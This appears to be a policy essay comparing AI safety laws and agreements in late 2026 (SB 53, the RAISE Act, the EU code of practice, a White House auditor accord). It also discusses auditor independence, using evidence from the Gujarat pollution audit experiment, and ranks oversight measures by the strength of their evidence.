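Until 2026, no American law required an AI developer to explain why it had weakened its safety policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not make false statements about how they follow the framework. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which matters because only insiders can easily see the standards a company applies in practice.

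SB 53 governs the framework that a company publishes to comply with it. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer could therefore make modest promises in its compliance framework, make more ambitious ones elsewhere, and drop the ambitious ones without having to explain why to California.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

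Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give the EU's AI Office a risk report on each of their most capable models before releasing it, and to explain changes to their safety frameworks. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models by fining companies, or by requiring them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers still set many of their own risk thresholds, so the Commission would first have to show that a company's standard was inadequate or that the company hadn't adequately followed it.

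In the United States, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

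The companies have since agreed that by 31 December each will hire its auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for its controls. Each company will write its own minimum standards for those controls, but these aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will be hired before there is a standard to audit against. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

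| | Status in early December 2026 | What it can detect | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Changes to the legal framework, false statements, reported incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to start in January 2027 | Much the same | No |
| EU code of practice | In use since 2025, with the AI Act's penalties behind it since August 2026 | Changes to frameworks, and weak risk reports | Yes, in the EU, through the AI Act |
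| White House accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December | Controls that don't work, if the auditor gets access | No |

Bills before Congress would give the federal government emergency powers over dangerous models, but for now an American developer can lower its standard and release a model the same day, as long as it publishes its reasons. Publication still has some value. Earlier comparisons of company policies relied on documents the companies chose to publish, but now a company can't remove its legally required framework without anyone noticing.

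### Who pays the auditor?

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a "giant loophole" in the White House deal under the heading "Who audits the AI auditors?". Desai's firm sells AI audits, but the question is a good one. Economists have tested an answer in another industry.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly moved some factories to a system in which the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund, and had other people repeat a random selection of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories then polluted less.

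The accord resembles the old system, because each AI company will hire its own auditor. Auditors' limited access to evidence is also a problem. Pistillo and colleagues note that in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, METR's study of Anthropic, most of the decisive evidence was missing from the public version. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power went to safety work, but that check was dropped partway through the study. The dropped check is more worrying than the omissions from the public version, because an auditor can still base its conclusions on evidence it has seen but may not publish.

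An AI audit is also harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, because there is no agreed way to measure how well an AI company watches its agents. Two inspectors using the same instrument should get similar smoke readings. The closest equivalent may be to plant errors and measure how many the company catches, because a second auditor could repeat the test and compare the catch rates.

### How strong is the evidence?

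The table ranks the measures by the strength of the evidence that they change what people do. A measure that works may still rank low because nobody has tested it properly.

| Measure | Best evidence | Tested with AI tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors whom the audited company doesn't choose or pay | A randomised field experiment in Indian factories | No |
| Accountability for accuracy | Small experiments with automated aids, no clear effect on pilots, and a ten-month forecasting experiment | Partly, through experiments on incentives |
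| Independent technical authority with audits | SUBSAFE's record since 1963, without a comparison group | No |
| Planted errors | Long use in airports, mostly as a measurement | Yes, but only as a one-off measurement |
| Stop rules | Long use in nuclear plants, with known failures | No |
| Random samples | Sound statistics, but little evidence about behaviour | Yes, as a measurement |
| Waivers that expire | Cases where their absence did harm | No |
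| High-reliability habits | Studies of organisations chosen for their success | No |
| Disclosure laws, and auditors whom the company hires | Too recent to judge | In use, with no results yet |

It is debatable how much weight to give SUBSAFE. Its record is more impressive than any of the laboratory results, but the programme combines a technical authority with audits, training and strict paperwork, and nobody can tell which of these contributed most. The accountability experiments isolate one cause, but most lasted only about an hour and used students.

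Planted errors and random samples rank in the middle because they measure a problem without fixing it. But they are cheap and quick to set up, and every measure above them in the table works better with the numbers they produce. An insurer without the budget for an independent engineering department can still pay someone to do eight hours of random checks a week, as long as that person doesn't report to the manager responsible for the deadline.
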